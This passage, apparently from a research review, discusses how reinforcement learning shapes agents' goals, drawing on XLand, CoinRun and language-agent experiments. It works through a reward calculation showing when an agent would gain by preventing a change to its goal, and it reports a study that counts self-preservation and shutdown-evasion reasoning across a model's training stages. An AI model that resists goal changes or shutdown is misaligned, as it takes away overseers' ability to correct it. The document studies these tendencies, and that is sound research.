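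This doesn't refute the claim that the agents steer, because steering requires a target but not any particular one. But if designers rewarded an outcome, we can conclude only that the agent probably steers towards something that went along with that outcome in training. Varied tasks can narrow the possibilities by separating things that used to occur together, as happened when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels.

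The argument applies most directly to training methods that adjust a policy's choices. A system that chose each action by searching for the highest predicted reward would come closer to seeking reward. AdA learns to predict reward, but it acts directly from its policy when it plays. It also receives its latest reward as an input. To test what it responds to, researchers could show it a reward of 1 while its stated goal plainly did not hold, and see whether it stopped working on the goal.

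### Pursuing a supplied goal and holding on to one

The XLand agent steered towards whatever goal its input specified. When experimenters replaced the goal partway through an episode, the agent followed the new one at once and showed no sign of keeping the old one.

XLand's training gave the agent little reason to resist a change of goal, because goals never changed during a training episode. Other training could favour holding on to a goal. Suppose an agent needs 60 steps to meet any goal, earns one point for each step the goal is met, and has its goal changed halfway through a 900-step episode. If the reward follows the displayed goal, the agent earns 390 points before the change and 390 after it, ignoring discounting. It would have earned 840 without the change, so it would gain 60 points by preventing it. If the reward instead kept following the original goal, an agent that obeyed the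 new instruction might earn only 390, while one that ignored it would earn 840. In XLand, the agent's results did affect which tasks the curriculum gave it next, but training credited its actions only with reward from the same episode.

A CoinRun agent's target is fixed in its weights, not given as an input, so it lasts from one episode to the next and no instruction can change it. The agent does nothing to protect this target. Researchers can give it a new goal by training it further, although Brown and Young found that traces of the first goal remain in its preferences. To resist such a change, an agent would have to detect that it was coming, predict its effects and have some way to prevent it. The training worlds described here gave agents no practice at this.

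There is a general argument that capable agents would learn to resist anyway, because staying able to act and having more resources help with almost any goal. Researchers call the expected tendency to pursue such things *instrumental convergence*. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for signs of it in OLMo-3, a language model with versions released from many stages of training. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 prompts, on themes such as evading shutdown and self-replication. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed this kind of reasoning.

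| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | 19 |
| After learning to prefer the better of two answers | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 |

The count rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting point. A larger version of the model also started at 36% and ended at 22%. Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the exact figures because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak.

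The experiment is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always produces more talk of self-preservation. It is weaker evidence about agents that act, because the prompts collected written answers and the training rewarded correct solutions to problems such as those in mathematics and programming, where avoiding shutdown earns no reward. A closer test would train agents in worlds where being switched off reduces their reward and they can try to prevent it.

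### Does the same selection act on language models?

Larger networks and larger task pools improved AdA's ability to adapt, which is some reason to expect the same selection in more capable systems. Unlike AdA, agents built on language models learn from an enormous amount of text before they receive any reward, so they already have many skills and ideas about goals, rewards and shutdown that an XLand agent could not have had. Reinforcement learning can strengthen any of these that happen to lead to reward.

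The closest parallel to AdA is an experiment by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They trained a small language model on series of up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong, and success in a later attempt also counted towards the reward for earlier ones. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning on separate attempts, with the same total number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

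| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Training across attempts, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | Training across attempts, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and shopping, the model trained across attempts did worse at first and much better by the third attempt. An agent that gave up early reward for information would show this pattern, but AdA's scores did not show it. The model also had fewer first attempts to learn from, which may explain part of its slow start. On two kinds of household chore that Jiang and colleagues left out of training, it succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% after ordinary training.

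Training on varied tasks helped in a related experiment. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model attempt ten groups of text tasks, including Wordle and Battleship, and trained it to prefer its more successful attempts. When they trained it only on the other groups, its success rate at picking the best of several slot machines rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. When they left out Mastermind instead, its performance on that game improved very little.

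Narrow training transfers poorly, as it did in CoinRun. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement in one text environment at a time. Its scores rose in that environment and fell in the others. Adding a little irrelevant detail to what the model saw, much like domain randomization, improved its results in the other environments. In a simulated science laboratory, the model's success rate stayed near zero despite extensive reinforcement learning, because outcome reward can't reinforce successes that never occur. The rate rose only after the researchers trained the model on expert demonstrations.

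*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports slightly better results for training in a single environment. Models of two sizes gained an average of 3.32 and 3.44 points in unseen environments, with losses in some cases.

Exploration can also come from sources other than reward. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) argues that language models lack curiosity about their environments, and attributes the curiosity of its fine-tuned models to their task-specific training data. Those models learned by imitating another model's attempts. Curiosity in a language-model agent therefore does not by itself show that outcome reward selected for it.
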